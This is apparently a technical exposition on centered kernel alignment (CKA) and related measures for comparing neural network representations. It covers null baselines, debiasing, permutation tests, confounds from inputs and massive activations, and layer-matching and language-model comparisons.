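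Suppose two layers each have 1,000 directions with a variance of 1, and none of the directions in one layer is related to any in the other. In both layers, one token in 500 (the same tokens in each) also has a very large activation in one extra unit. CKA is 0.28 if that activation is 100, 0.86 if it is 200, and above 0.999 if it is 1,000, even though the layers share only which tokens have the large activation. If CKA were computed only on the last token of each text, and the large activations occurred only on the first, they would not affect the score.

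In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a few units with massive activations dominated the CKA scores between the middle layers of two Qwen3 models. Middle layers of the two models had a CKA of 0.99, although one model solved 24.5% of a set of mathematics problems and the other 82.9%. The scores averaged 0.98 across the middle layers and varied so little that almost any layer seemed to match any other. When Yang and colleagues left out the 1% of units with the largest average activations in each model, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth, and the CKA of the last layers was only 0.38. This change after removing so few units is evidence that the original scores were inflated. The difference in test scores is weaker evidence, because a strong and a weak model could still arrange most tokens alike.

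Some models are more exposed to this problem than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance there, while in models like Llama it took hundreds. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual outliers because it was trained with a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that when a model was given a separate channel for its answers, the outliers formed again in that channel, but that normalising the vectors the attention layers compare suppressed them.

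### Whether variance tracks what later layers use

Defenders of CKA can reply that strong directions deserve more weight because later layers respond to them more. In support of this, Kornblith and colleagues argue that training is sensitive to scale, and Braun and colleagues found that an idle unit with large activations makes a network fragile when its weights are noisy. Kornblith and colleagues add that distances between activations, which depend mostly on the large components, are useful in practice, for example in programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting.

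A direction's effect on the next layer depends on its outgoing weight as well as its spread. A feature with a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 moves an output as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, but the first has 100 times the variance. If both of the layers being compared contain both features, the first counts 10,000 times as much in CKA. Lampinen and colleagues' networks compensated for the hard feature's low variance in this way. When the researchers shifted the activations along either feature's direction, they could flip the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, so the output layer used both features. The hard feature needed a smaller shift.

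When only the layer's two strongest principal components were kept, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. Judging components by their variance would therefore miss the ones needed for the hard feature, which is half of the network's task.

Variance did predict what new layers would learn to use. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representation, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one, which carried more variance. CKA's weighting is therefore easier to justify for studying what further training would learn to use than for studying what a network already computes.

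The evidence is mixed on whether models depend on very large activations. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual units in the last layers to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the units that dominated cosine similarity made almost no difference. The mismatch between a unit's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites evidence that removing massive activations can make a model worse, and describes them as a constant bias that influences where the model directs its attention. These results are compatible, since they concern different layers and models. Even a unit that a model needs may serve the same function for every text. If two models both have such a unit, they share a mechanism, but this is very weak evidence that they represent the texts' content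 similarly.

So low variance is poor evidence that a direction is unimportant, even though high variance is a reasonable hint that it matters for something. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted low-variance components from a layer to show that CKA is insensitive to them. Their test belongs with the evidence on behaviour.

### Standardising, whitening and their costs

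The simplest remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This turns the rectangle back into the square and raises their CKA from 0.78 to 1. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the models' word similarities matched people's judgments after each one. Standardising worked best and helped in every layer except the early ones of BERT. It also removed much of the apparent decline in quality towards the last layers, so at least part of that decline was an artefact of a few units.

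Standardising gives a unit that barely varies as much weight as any other. It also makes CKA depend on the choice of axes, because rotating a layer before standardising it changes the result. And it helps only if the strong direction lies along individual units. Suppose each layer has 100 units with equal variance. Half of each unit's variance comes from one signal shared by all the units in both layers, and the other half is independent of every other unit. Standardising changes nothing here because the variances are already equal, and CKA stays at 0.97. The easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks was also spread across units, since most of them responded to it.

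Dropping the strongest principal components removes such shared signals and does not depend on the axes, but researchers have to choose how many to drop. Timkey and van Schijndel dropped seven, following a rule of thumb of one for every hundred units. This generally improved agreement with people's judgments, but agreement remained poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, dropping only one component worked better. The strongest component may also be what the layers have in common. In the example at the start of this section, dropping it lowers CKA from 0.98 to 0.

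Leaving out specific units, as Yang and colleagues did, is less drastic, but the 1% cut-off is arbitrary and the units may have a function. They were training the smaller Qwen3 model to imitate the larger one's hidden layers, which eventually ruined the smaller model's performance in mathematics. When they excluded the massive units from this training, in case those units were distorting it, the final score fell further, from 11.3% to 5.6%. Units that are left out to make a similarity map easier to read may still matter for the model's performance.

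Whitening is the strongest correction because it gives every direction the same variance, but it brings back the problems of CCA, including its failure when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. After whitening, the eleven-component layers would score 0.09, which is right if every direction matters equally and far too low if the low-variance ones are noise. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the two outputs could depend on at most two directions of the last hidden layer, so whitening would give most of the weight to directions that don't affect the outputs.

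Davari and colleagues still think measures that don't change under invertible linear maps can be useful when there are clearly more inputs than units, as is often the case near the end of a large network. In their tests, multiplying a layer's activations by a random invertible matrix could reduce CKA to nearly 0, even though multiplying by the inverse would undo the change exactly.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a new measure alone can solve the problem. Soft matching, for instance, limits how units may pair up, but it still relies on correlations between units, which a strong, easy feature can also dominate. Interventions on the network help to confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose their targets with methods that also favour high variance. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the network does, so that it is obvious when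 the features found so far can't account for all of its behaviour.

Procrustes remains a practical compromise between CKA and CCA. Reporting the participation ratio beside a CKA score also takes little extra computation. A ratio of 2.2 in a layer of eleven components means that one or two of them may have determined the score, and recomputing CKA without the strongest few tests this directly. If the score stays high, the agreement extends beyond the removed components.

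## How the choice and number of inputs change the score

Even when no single direction dominates, two layers can have a high CKA because the researcher used too few inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units per layer, two tables of random numbers have a CKA of about 0.80. Using more inputs fixes this, but some kinds of inputs make unrelated networks look alike no matter how many we use.

### The null baseline

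The null baseline is the score a measure gives to unrelated representations. To derive it for linear CKA, suppose X and Y each have n rows and p columns, and every entry is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. In the form of CKA that compares units, the numerator is ‖YᵀX‖² and the denominator is ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖.

Each of the p² entries of YᵀX is the dot product of two unrelated lists of n numbers. These dot products are negative as often as positive, but they don't cancel because the numerator adds up their squares. The squares average n, so the numerator is about np².

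In XᵀX, the p diagonal entries are dot products of a unit with itself. Each is about n, so their squares add up to about pn². The other entries, roughly p² of them, pair different units, and their squares again average n. The total is pn² + p²n, or np(n + p), and YᵀY gives the same. This leaves:

CKA ≈ np² / (np(n + p)) = p / (n + p)

| Inputs | Baseline, 512 units | Baseline, 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
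| 100 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Wide layers look alike because their Gram matrices show little except that each input resembles itself. With 4,096 units, an input's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with another input is typically around 64 in magnitude. The same thing happens with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is too small.

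If the layers have p₁ and p₂ units, the baseline becomes √(p₁p₂ / ((n + p₁)(n + p₂))). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) use the same approximation, apart from a negligible term, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

Trained layers usually have a lower baseline than random numbers because their units are correlated. The same calculation then gives a baseline of D / (n + D), where n is the number of inputs and D is the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. With 1,000 inputs, a 4,096-unit layer with a D of 25 has a baseline of only about 0.02. Using the layer's width in place of D gives the highest possible baseline.

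### Debiased and minibatch CKA

The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which compare each input with itself. In the random example, each of the n diagonal products is about p², so together they account for the whole numerator of np². The off-diagonal products average 0.

We can't simply delete the diagonals after centring, because each unit's average already includes the inputs we are comparing. The usual remedy is an estimator of HSIC by Song and colleagues, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. It starts from the uncentred Gram matrices, sets their diagonals to 0 and does the centring with two correction terms:

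HSIC₁ = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) + kl / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

K and L are the two tables without their diagonals, kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of their i-th rows, and k and l are the sums of all their entries. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator. It can be negative when two layers are less similar than chance would predict. For the square and the rectangle from the earlier sections, it is 0.59 instead of 0.78.

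Although each estimate of HSIC is unbiased, their ratio is not, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The remaining error is small when there are many inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and found a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 after shuffling the inputs of one layer. With standard CKA, the average score after such a shuffle could have been as high as 0.08.

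Debiasing also makes CKA practical for large datasets. To avoid holding every activation in memory, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, split the inputs into small batches. They calculated the three debiased HSIC values for each batch and averaged each value over the batches before dividing. They proved that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset. Standard HSIC would not work with such small batches, because two unrelated 512-unit layers would score about 0.94 in batches of 32. With the debiased version, *Objectives Matter* (2023) found no noticeable difference between batch sizes from 32 to 1,024, or between samples of 1,000 and 1,000,000 images.

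### Comparing networks with brains

The baseline matters most in neuroscience, where recordings often have more measurements than images. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track blood flow, for 720 images, and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854 images. They repeated each comparison with the brain responses shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, and again with random numbers in place of the responses.

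Standard CKA was high for the random numbers. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled one, and for MEG the two were equal. Debiased CKA was about 0 for random and shuffled data, and positive only for fMRI in the correct order. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual regions match early network layers and later regions match later layers. Debiased CKA may have found no match for MEG because the recordings were noisy or because of how the researchers processed them, so the result doesn't show that the networks and the brain have nothing in common.

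Standard CKA also makes brain regions hard to compare with one another. The first visual area, V1, had 997 measurement points on average, while a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had 112. If both contained only noise, V1 would still score about twice as high with any given network layer because it has more measurement points.

Murphy and colleagues noticed that shuffled brain responses did not score the same as random numbers. They suggest that standard CKA detects a general pattern that brain responses share whatever the image, but a difference in participation ratio is a simpler explanation. For linear CKA, the average score over all possible shuffles is exactly √(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1), where D_X and D_Y are the participation ratios of the two measured tables. These ratios depend on how each system spreads its variance, not on anything the two systems share. Brain responses are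 more correlated than random numbers, so their participation ratio is lower, which is enough to change the score.

### When the units are a sample too

An electrode array records a few hundred of the many neurons in a brain region. Debiased CKA corrects for having few inputs but not for having few units, and Chun and colleagues show that it then comes out too low. If all units have the same variance, the measured score is approximately

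true CKA / √((1 + (D_X − 1)/p_X)(1 + (D_Y − 1)/p_Y))

Here p_X and p_Y are the numbers of recorded units, and D_X and D_Y are the participation ratios of the full populations. Suppose two populations are perfectly aligned and each varies equally in 300 directions. If we record 200 units from each, debiased CKA is only about 0.40. A network layer needs no correction when a researcher uses all of its units, but randomly selecting some of them to save memory creates the same problem.

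Murphy and colleagues concluded that debiasing makes CKA insensitive to the number of units, because debiased CKA gave 0 for random data of any width. Chun and colleagues reply that this is true only when the real similarity is 0. The formula divides the real similarity by a factor, and 0 divided by any factor is still 0.

Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out both the products of an input with itself and the products of a unit with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys, each with about 1,000 electrodes across three visual areas. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of the same monkey should have a CKA of 1 on average. The new estimator gave values close to 1 even with few electrodes, while standard and debiased CKA gave values that were far too low.

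The correction changes how well networks seem to match the brain. Their late layers matched the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late visual area, less closely than their early layers matched V1. But the monkeys also matched each other less closely in IT, with a corrected CKA of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 in V1. Relative to this agreement between animals, the networks did about equally well in both areas.

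Kang and colleagues explain the loss in terms of principal components. With few neurons, the measured components are mixtures of the true ones, and the weaker components are mixed most. This can reverse the ranking of two models. In a simulation with 200 stimuli and 30 neurons, scored with a version of SVCCA, one model matched the brain's three strongest components and another matched the next three. The second model was more similar overall, but the first had the higher measured score. For CKA, Chun and colleagues' formula implies that the brain's contribution to the error is the same for every model, so a reversal should be less likely if all the models' units are available.

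Kang and colleagues also estimate the true similarity by working backwards from the mixed components. In simulations with about 20 neurons, they recovered a score close to the correct value of 1. The accuracy of their method depends on its assumption that the variances of the true components fall off as a power law.

### Permutation tests

Debiasing requires a formula for the particular measure. A permutation test finds the null baseline for any measure by shuffling the data:

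1. Calculate the score with the inputs in their correct order.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation matrix, so that each input's activity in one layer is paired with a random input's activity in the other.
3. Calculate the score again, and repeat with, say, 999 different shuffles.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the correct order, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

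The p-value estimates how often a score this high would arise if inputs were paired arbitrarily between the layers. Shuffling the pairing keeps each layer's internal geometry, including its width and dominant directions, and removes only the correspondence between the layers.

We can match the square's four corners to the rectangle's in only 24 ways, so we can check them all. The score depends only on which corners of the rectangle we match to the square's opposite corners.

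| Position of the square's opposite corners in the rectangle | Orders | Linear CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite corners (the correct order) | 8 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Two ends of a long side | 8 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Two ends of a short side | 8 | 0.08 | −0.99 |

With only four inputs, a CKA of 0.78 is no evidence of a relation, because a third of all orders of the inputs score as high as the correct one. Linear CKA averages 0.52 over all the orders, while debiased CKA averages 0. The debiased scores still vary widely from order to order, so removing the bias doesn't make up for having too few inputs.

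With many inputs, by contrast, a trivial relation can pass the test. For random layers with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, shuffled scores typically differ from their average by only about 0.0003. A score of 0.805 would therefore exceed every shuffled score, although the debiased CKA would be below 0.01. To address this, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* rescales each score relative to its shuffled scores instead of reporting only its rank among them. The calibrated score is above 0 only when the raw score passes the test, so layers of different widths have the same zero point. The paper uses this score to re-examine claims that large models converge.

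The test's guarantee holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information if the layers are unrelated. Successive frames of a film are not exchangeable. Two unrelated signals that drift slowly often rise or fall together, but shuffling single frames destroys the drift, so the test overstates how surprising the agreement is. Tokens from the same text raise a similar concern, which researchers can reduce by shuffling whole texts and keeping the tokens within each text in order.

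A permutation test also cannot identify what two layers have in common. The layers in the last section that shared only a few tokens with very large activations would easily pass it, because shuffling the tokens separates those activations.

### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels usually produce similar activity in the early layers of any network, including one with random weights. Two early layers can have a high CKA because both preserve these similarities between images. Debiasing and permutation tests do not remove this effect, because the correspondence between the layers is real.

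We can work out how much this contributes by treating the raw inputs as another representation. Let r_X and r_Y be the CKA of each layer with the inputs. Then:

CKA(X, Y) = r_X r_Y + √(1 − r_X²) √(1 − r_Y²) × s

The number s measures how similar the two layers' Gram matrices are after we subtract from each the part proportional to the inputs' Gram matrix. If both layers have a CKA of 0.9 with the inputs and nothing else in common, s is 0 and their CKA with each other is 0.81. Even if s were −1, the lowest value the formula allows, their CKA would be 0.62.

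*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction close to reporting s. The method uses regression to find the multiple of the inputs' similarity table that best fits each layer's table, and subtracts that multiple from the layer's table. The remainder may no longer be a valid Gram matrix, so the method also removes its negative eigenvalues before calculating CKA.

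A comparison of the first layers of image classifiers, using 20 images, illustrates the problem. Two networks whose weights had been scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a copy trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95. After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the scrambled pair, 0.72 to 0.43, as we would expect.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 image collection with one trained on the much larger ImageNet. They counted a pair as detected if its score was clearly above the scores between networks with scrambled weights. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, standard CKA detected either none of the pairs or 28%, depending on how they scrambled the weights, while corrected CKA detected all of them. From the fifth block onwards, corrected CKA detected at most 4% of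 the pairs.

Later layers may differ because the two collections contain different kinds of objects. The correction may also work less well in later layers, because it assumes that input similarity contributes linearly to a layer's similarity, while each layer transforms the inputs further. Subtracting the previous layer's similarity table instead of the inputs' table raised detection in the fifth block from 4% to 78% for one kind of scrambling, but did not raise it for the other. This subtraction also discards everything the layer has kept from earlier layers.

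Whether to correct for the geometry that layers inherit from the pixels depends on what we want to know. That geometry is part of the answer if we are asking whether two layers arrange the images in the same way. But it is a confounder, a shared cause that makes the networks look related, if we want to know whether training taught them similar things. However, a network could also learn to preserve just the pixel differences that matter for its task, and the correction would remove this learned structure too.

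### Different features with the same geometry

Subtracting pixel similarity does not help when two networks use different features that happen to vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues created such a case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022) by adding a single pixel to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended only on the image's category. A network trained on the altered images classified them perfectly but performed near chance when the pixel was missing. A network trained on the original images ignored the pixel.

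Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the two networks' RSA score was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. When the positions did not mirror the ordinary network's geometry, the score was much lower, even though the network trained on those images relied just as completely on a single pixel.

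The same trick worked with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. Networks that relied on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as closely as networks trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures did. These results are for RSA, but the trick should also work on CKA.

One could fairly object that natural features would rarely line up as well as the pixel positions, which Dujmović and colleagues designed to produce a match. They reply that natural categories form hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a network that uses only texture could arrange the categories much as one that uses only shape does. A partial match is therefore plausible, although the pixel experiments don't show how strong it would be in ordinary photographs.

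A better choice of test images can expose the difference. When Dujmović and colleagues removed the pixel, the score between the ordinary network and the pixel network became low. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) recommends combining natural images with controlled ones that separate features which usually occur together, and testing on categories left out of the original analysis. To separate shape from texture, for example, we could use pictures of cats with the texture of elephant skin. Controlled images can only separate features that the researcher has thought of.

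The choice of inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies sets of inputs with a symmetry, such as a ring of directions that looks the same after a rotation. Many representations then work equally well but have different similarity tables. Randomness in training can make a network drift from one of these representations to another, so its similarity table changes while its function does not. The paper also reports this effect in networks trained on images, where the symmetry was not obvious from the data.

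### From one dataset to another

Researchers usually measure similarity on one dataset and then draw general conclusions about the models. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this generalization on 64 image models and 23 datasets. For each dataset, they calculated CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, and then correlated these scores between each pair of datasets.

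The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Two models that are more alike than most on one dataset therefore tend to be so on another, but one dataset's scores account for only a little over half of the variation in another's. The scores themselves transfer less well because their range changes from dataset to dataset, so two models with a CKA of 0.7 on photographs of flowers may have a different score on medical scans.

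Similarity scores measured on different collections of varied everyday objects agreed well with each other, while scores from aircraft photographs and two sets of medical images agreed with scores from almost no other dataset. Even scores on ImageNet, the most common choice, predicted scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fairly poorly. More images from the same source would not fix this, since 10,000 varied images were already enough to estimate linear CKA accurately on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

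The consistency of scores also depended on how the models were trained. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between models trained on labels and models trained to match images with captions. Model size had a smaller effect, and model design had very little. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, which makes its representation less useful for images outside those categories.

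The evidence for this explanation is not conclusive, because the models differed in more than their training method. For example, only the caption-trained models had learned from the largest datasets. The comparison also took the activations of self-supervised models from a pooling layer, which may be further from the models' final task than the layers used for the others. Comparing the groups at several depths would help separate the effect of training from that of the chosen layer.

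## How scores behave across layers and across models

A single CKA score is hard to interpret because it depends on the inputs, the width of the layers and any directions along which the activations vary strongly. Researchers therefore often compute many scores and look for a pattern, such as which layer of one network is most similar to a given layer of another. The best evidence for CKA comes from this kind of test.

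### Matching layers between networks

In their layer-matching test, Kornblith and colleagues checked how often each measure matched a layer to the one at the same depth in another copy of the network. They left out the output layer of their ten-layer image classifiers, so there were nine candidates and guessing would be right about 11% of the time. They ran the same test on ten copies of a Transformer that translates English into German, recording the activity at four positions within each of the encoder's twelve sublayers.

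| Measure | Image classifiers | Transformers, range over four positions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% | 70.5–76.5% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% | 80.8–95.8% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | not reported |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
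| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |

HSIC is CKA without the final normalisation, so its poor result shows how much that step matters. The CCA measures did little or no better than guessing on the image classifiers but well on the Transformers, probably because of layer width. The classifier's first layers have 16,384 activations per image and its last hidden layer has 64. With the 50,000 images in this test, even an unrelated layer of 16,384 units would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33 with any narrower layer, so CCA tends to give wide layers higher scores whatever their depth. The Transformer's layers all have the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens. CKA's large lead on the image classifiers is therefore good evidence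 that it works on layers of different widths, but not that it is generally the better measure.

A measure can also pass the test by a tiny margin, for example with a score of 0.991 for the correct layer and 0.990 for its neighbour. Researchers still use the test to judge new measures. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), for instance, applies it to separately trained copies of GPT-2.

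### Reading a heatmap

A heatmap shows the scores for all pairs of layers. The rows are the layers of one network and the columns are the layers of another, or of the same network, in order from input to output. Brighter cells usually mean higher scores. Within one network, the diagonal is always 1 because each layer is compared with itself, and a bright band around the diagonal means that the representation changes gradually from layer to layer. Between two networks, the diagonal need not be bright, so a band there suggests that both go through similar stages in the same order. If one network is twice as deep, the band links layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 5 of 10 and layer 10 of 20. Kornblith and colleagues saw this between classifiers of different depths, as if the extra layers had been inserted between the existing ones.

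A bright square on a heatmap of CKA scores between layers means that a run of layers all score highly with one another. Kornblith and colleagues found one in a classifier whose layers they had repeated eight times. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last layer, and its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 94.8% when they repeated the layers only twice. They then fitted a simple classifier to each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This test matters because a few directions with high variance in the activations could have produced the high CKA scores on their own.

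Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated CKA within each class and averaged the results, which suggests that the heatmaps reflect more than the networks' separation of the same ten classes. They also found that early layers were similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and much less similar to those of untrained networks. Scores between networks approached 1 as width increased, but the null baseline also rises with width and may account for part of the increase.

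### Why residual connections make neighbouring layers similar

In a network with residual connections, an input x leaves a block of layers as y = x + f(x), where f(x) is the update that the block computes. Suppose that x has variance a in every direction, and that the update f(x) has variance v in every direction and is uncorrelated with x. The covariance between x and y is then a in each direction, and the variance of y is a + v. With many inputs, the CKA between the block's input and output is:

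CKA = a² / (a × (a + v)) = a / (a + v)

If a residual block adds an update that is unrelated to its input and has a tenth of the input's variance, the CKA between the block's input and output is 0.91, whether the block detects faces or adds random noise. The CKA between the input and the update alone is 0. After ten such blocks with unrelated updates of the same size, CKA with the original input has fallen to 0.5. The tenth block's own input and output score 0.95, higher than the first block's 0.91, because each update is the same size but the total it is added to has grown.

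*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that activation vectors in language models get longer with depth, and that the vectors at adjacent layers are more similar in larger models.

Heatmaps of residual networks usually show a checkerboard, because activations recorded just after an addition resemble one another, while those inside the blocks do not. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) finds that layers inside the blocks are similar mostly to themselves, and suggests that each block makes a distinct change.

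Residual connections can also make two different networks look alike. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) compared ordinary networks with spiking ones, whose units communicate in pulses. CKA between the two rose back to nearly 1 each time a residual connection rejoined the main path. If the networks have similar first layers, these connections can carry that similarity into very deep layers. A high score between neighbouring layers of a residual network is therefore weak evidence that either layer is redundant.

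### Block structure in wide and deep networks

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith made heatmaps for residual image classifiers with up to 224 layers or up to ten times the usual width. The smaller networks mainly showed the checkerboard. The larger ones showed a big bright square, which the researchers called block structure, usually in the last two of the network's three stages. The square also appeared in networks without residual connections, so those connections were not the cause. Narrower networks developed it too when they had fewer training images, which indicates that it depended on the network's size relative to its training data.

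At first, block structure looked like a sign of redundancy. The accuracy of simple classifiers hardly improved from one layer to the next inside the square on the heatmap, and deleting blocks of layers from the middle stage had little effect on the network's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues suggested using the heatmaps to find layers to remove. However, a single principal component explained most of the variance in the layers inside the square, and subtracting it nearly eliminated the square. These layers also differed greatly between networks with the same design but different random starts, even though the layers outside the square were fairly similar.

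*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, by the same three researchers, identifies the cause. Most test images had small values along the first principal component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same design they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly, but a plain white image did not, and the second network showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the square disappeared in all three networks they tested. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

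The same few images can dominate the variance in successive layers of one network, which raises the similarity scores between those layers, while different images dominate in another network. If 1% of the images account for almost all the variance in one network and a different 1% do so in another, the first principal components of the two networks have a correlation of about −0.01. CKA between the networks is then about 0.0001, however similar their representations of the other 98% of images are.

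The bright square is therefore poor evidence that the layers are redundant, because it shows almost nothing about how they represent most images. The low CKA between networks is equally poor evidence that they learned different things. But the results from deleting layers and fitting simple classifiers do not depend on CKA, and they still suggest that some of the layers contribute little.

Nguyen and colleagues removed block structure by penalising the first principal component during training whenever it explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. Accuracy did not fall, and it rose slightly on CIFAR-100. Separately trained networks also became more alike. Randomly changing the colours of the training images weakened block structure too, which fits the explanation based on backgrounds. These experiments used large networks and small datasets, so they don't show whether images with large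 activations dominate the scores of models trained on far more data.

### Comparing language models

Language models often have high CKA scores with one another, but models closer in size or origin do not always score higher. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared Pythia models, which share a design but differ in size. The middle layers of the 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models were substantially similar to those of the 6.9-billion model. The 2.8-billion model had low scores with it, despite being closer in size. Perhaps different tokens or units dominate the 2.8-billion model's activity, much as different backgrounds did in the image classifiers.

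*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports moderate to high linear CKA for most pairs of instruction-trained models, despite differences in design and training data. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) found scores above 0.8 for most pairs that did not include a Llama model, so CKA could hardly distinguish the Qwen, Mistral and InternLM families. CKA also gave a surprisingly low score to a distilled model and the Qwen2.5 family it came from. The paper proposes a rival measure that rates this pair as similar, but CKA's low score may be correct, since further training can change the geometry of a model's representations. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a few units with very large activations can produce them between models of very different ability, as happened with the two Qwen3 models that had a CKA of 0.99.

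Layers can also be compared by a text's nearest neighbours, the other texts with the most similar activations. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found the ten nearest neighbours of one text in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B and in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Seven texts appeared on both lists. Many of these seven ended by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter, so both layers may simply have responded to that phrase. The paper argues, based on the neighbours found in other layers, that such obvious features do not explain the similarity in general.

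### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that models become more alike as they improve, even if one learns from images and another from text. Images and text are both products of the same world, and the hypothesis is that models converge on a shared statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things.

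Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of separate events. Their models learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best solution makes the dot product of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

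PMI(a, b) = log (P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)))

Two independent events that each occur 10% of the time would occur together 1% of the time. If they actually occur together 4% of the time, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence is 4. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, two images occur together as often as their captions do, so the image model and the text model have the same Gram matrix up to an additive constant. Centring removes the constant, so their linear CKA would be 1.

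Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out much of what an image shows. They found that longer, more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and image models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" relies mainly on neighbourhood overlap, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations, while weaker models varied more. But the collection mixed large Transformers with many small networks trained on different image sets, some of them synthetic, so differences in training data and model design may explain part of this pattern.

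To compare image models with language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and took the highest similarity score over all pairs of layers. Better language models had higher scores with image models. Language models with higher scores against one image model, DINOv2, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Scores were higher for CLIP models, which are trained on captioned images and so have already learned from language.

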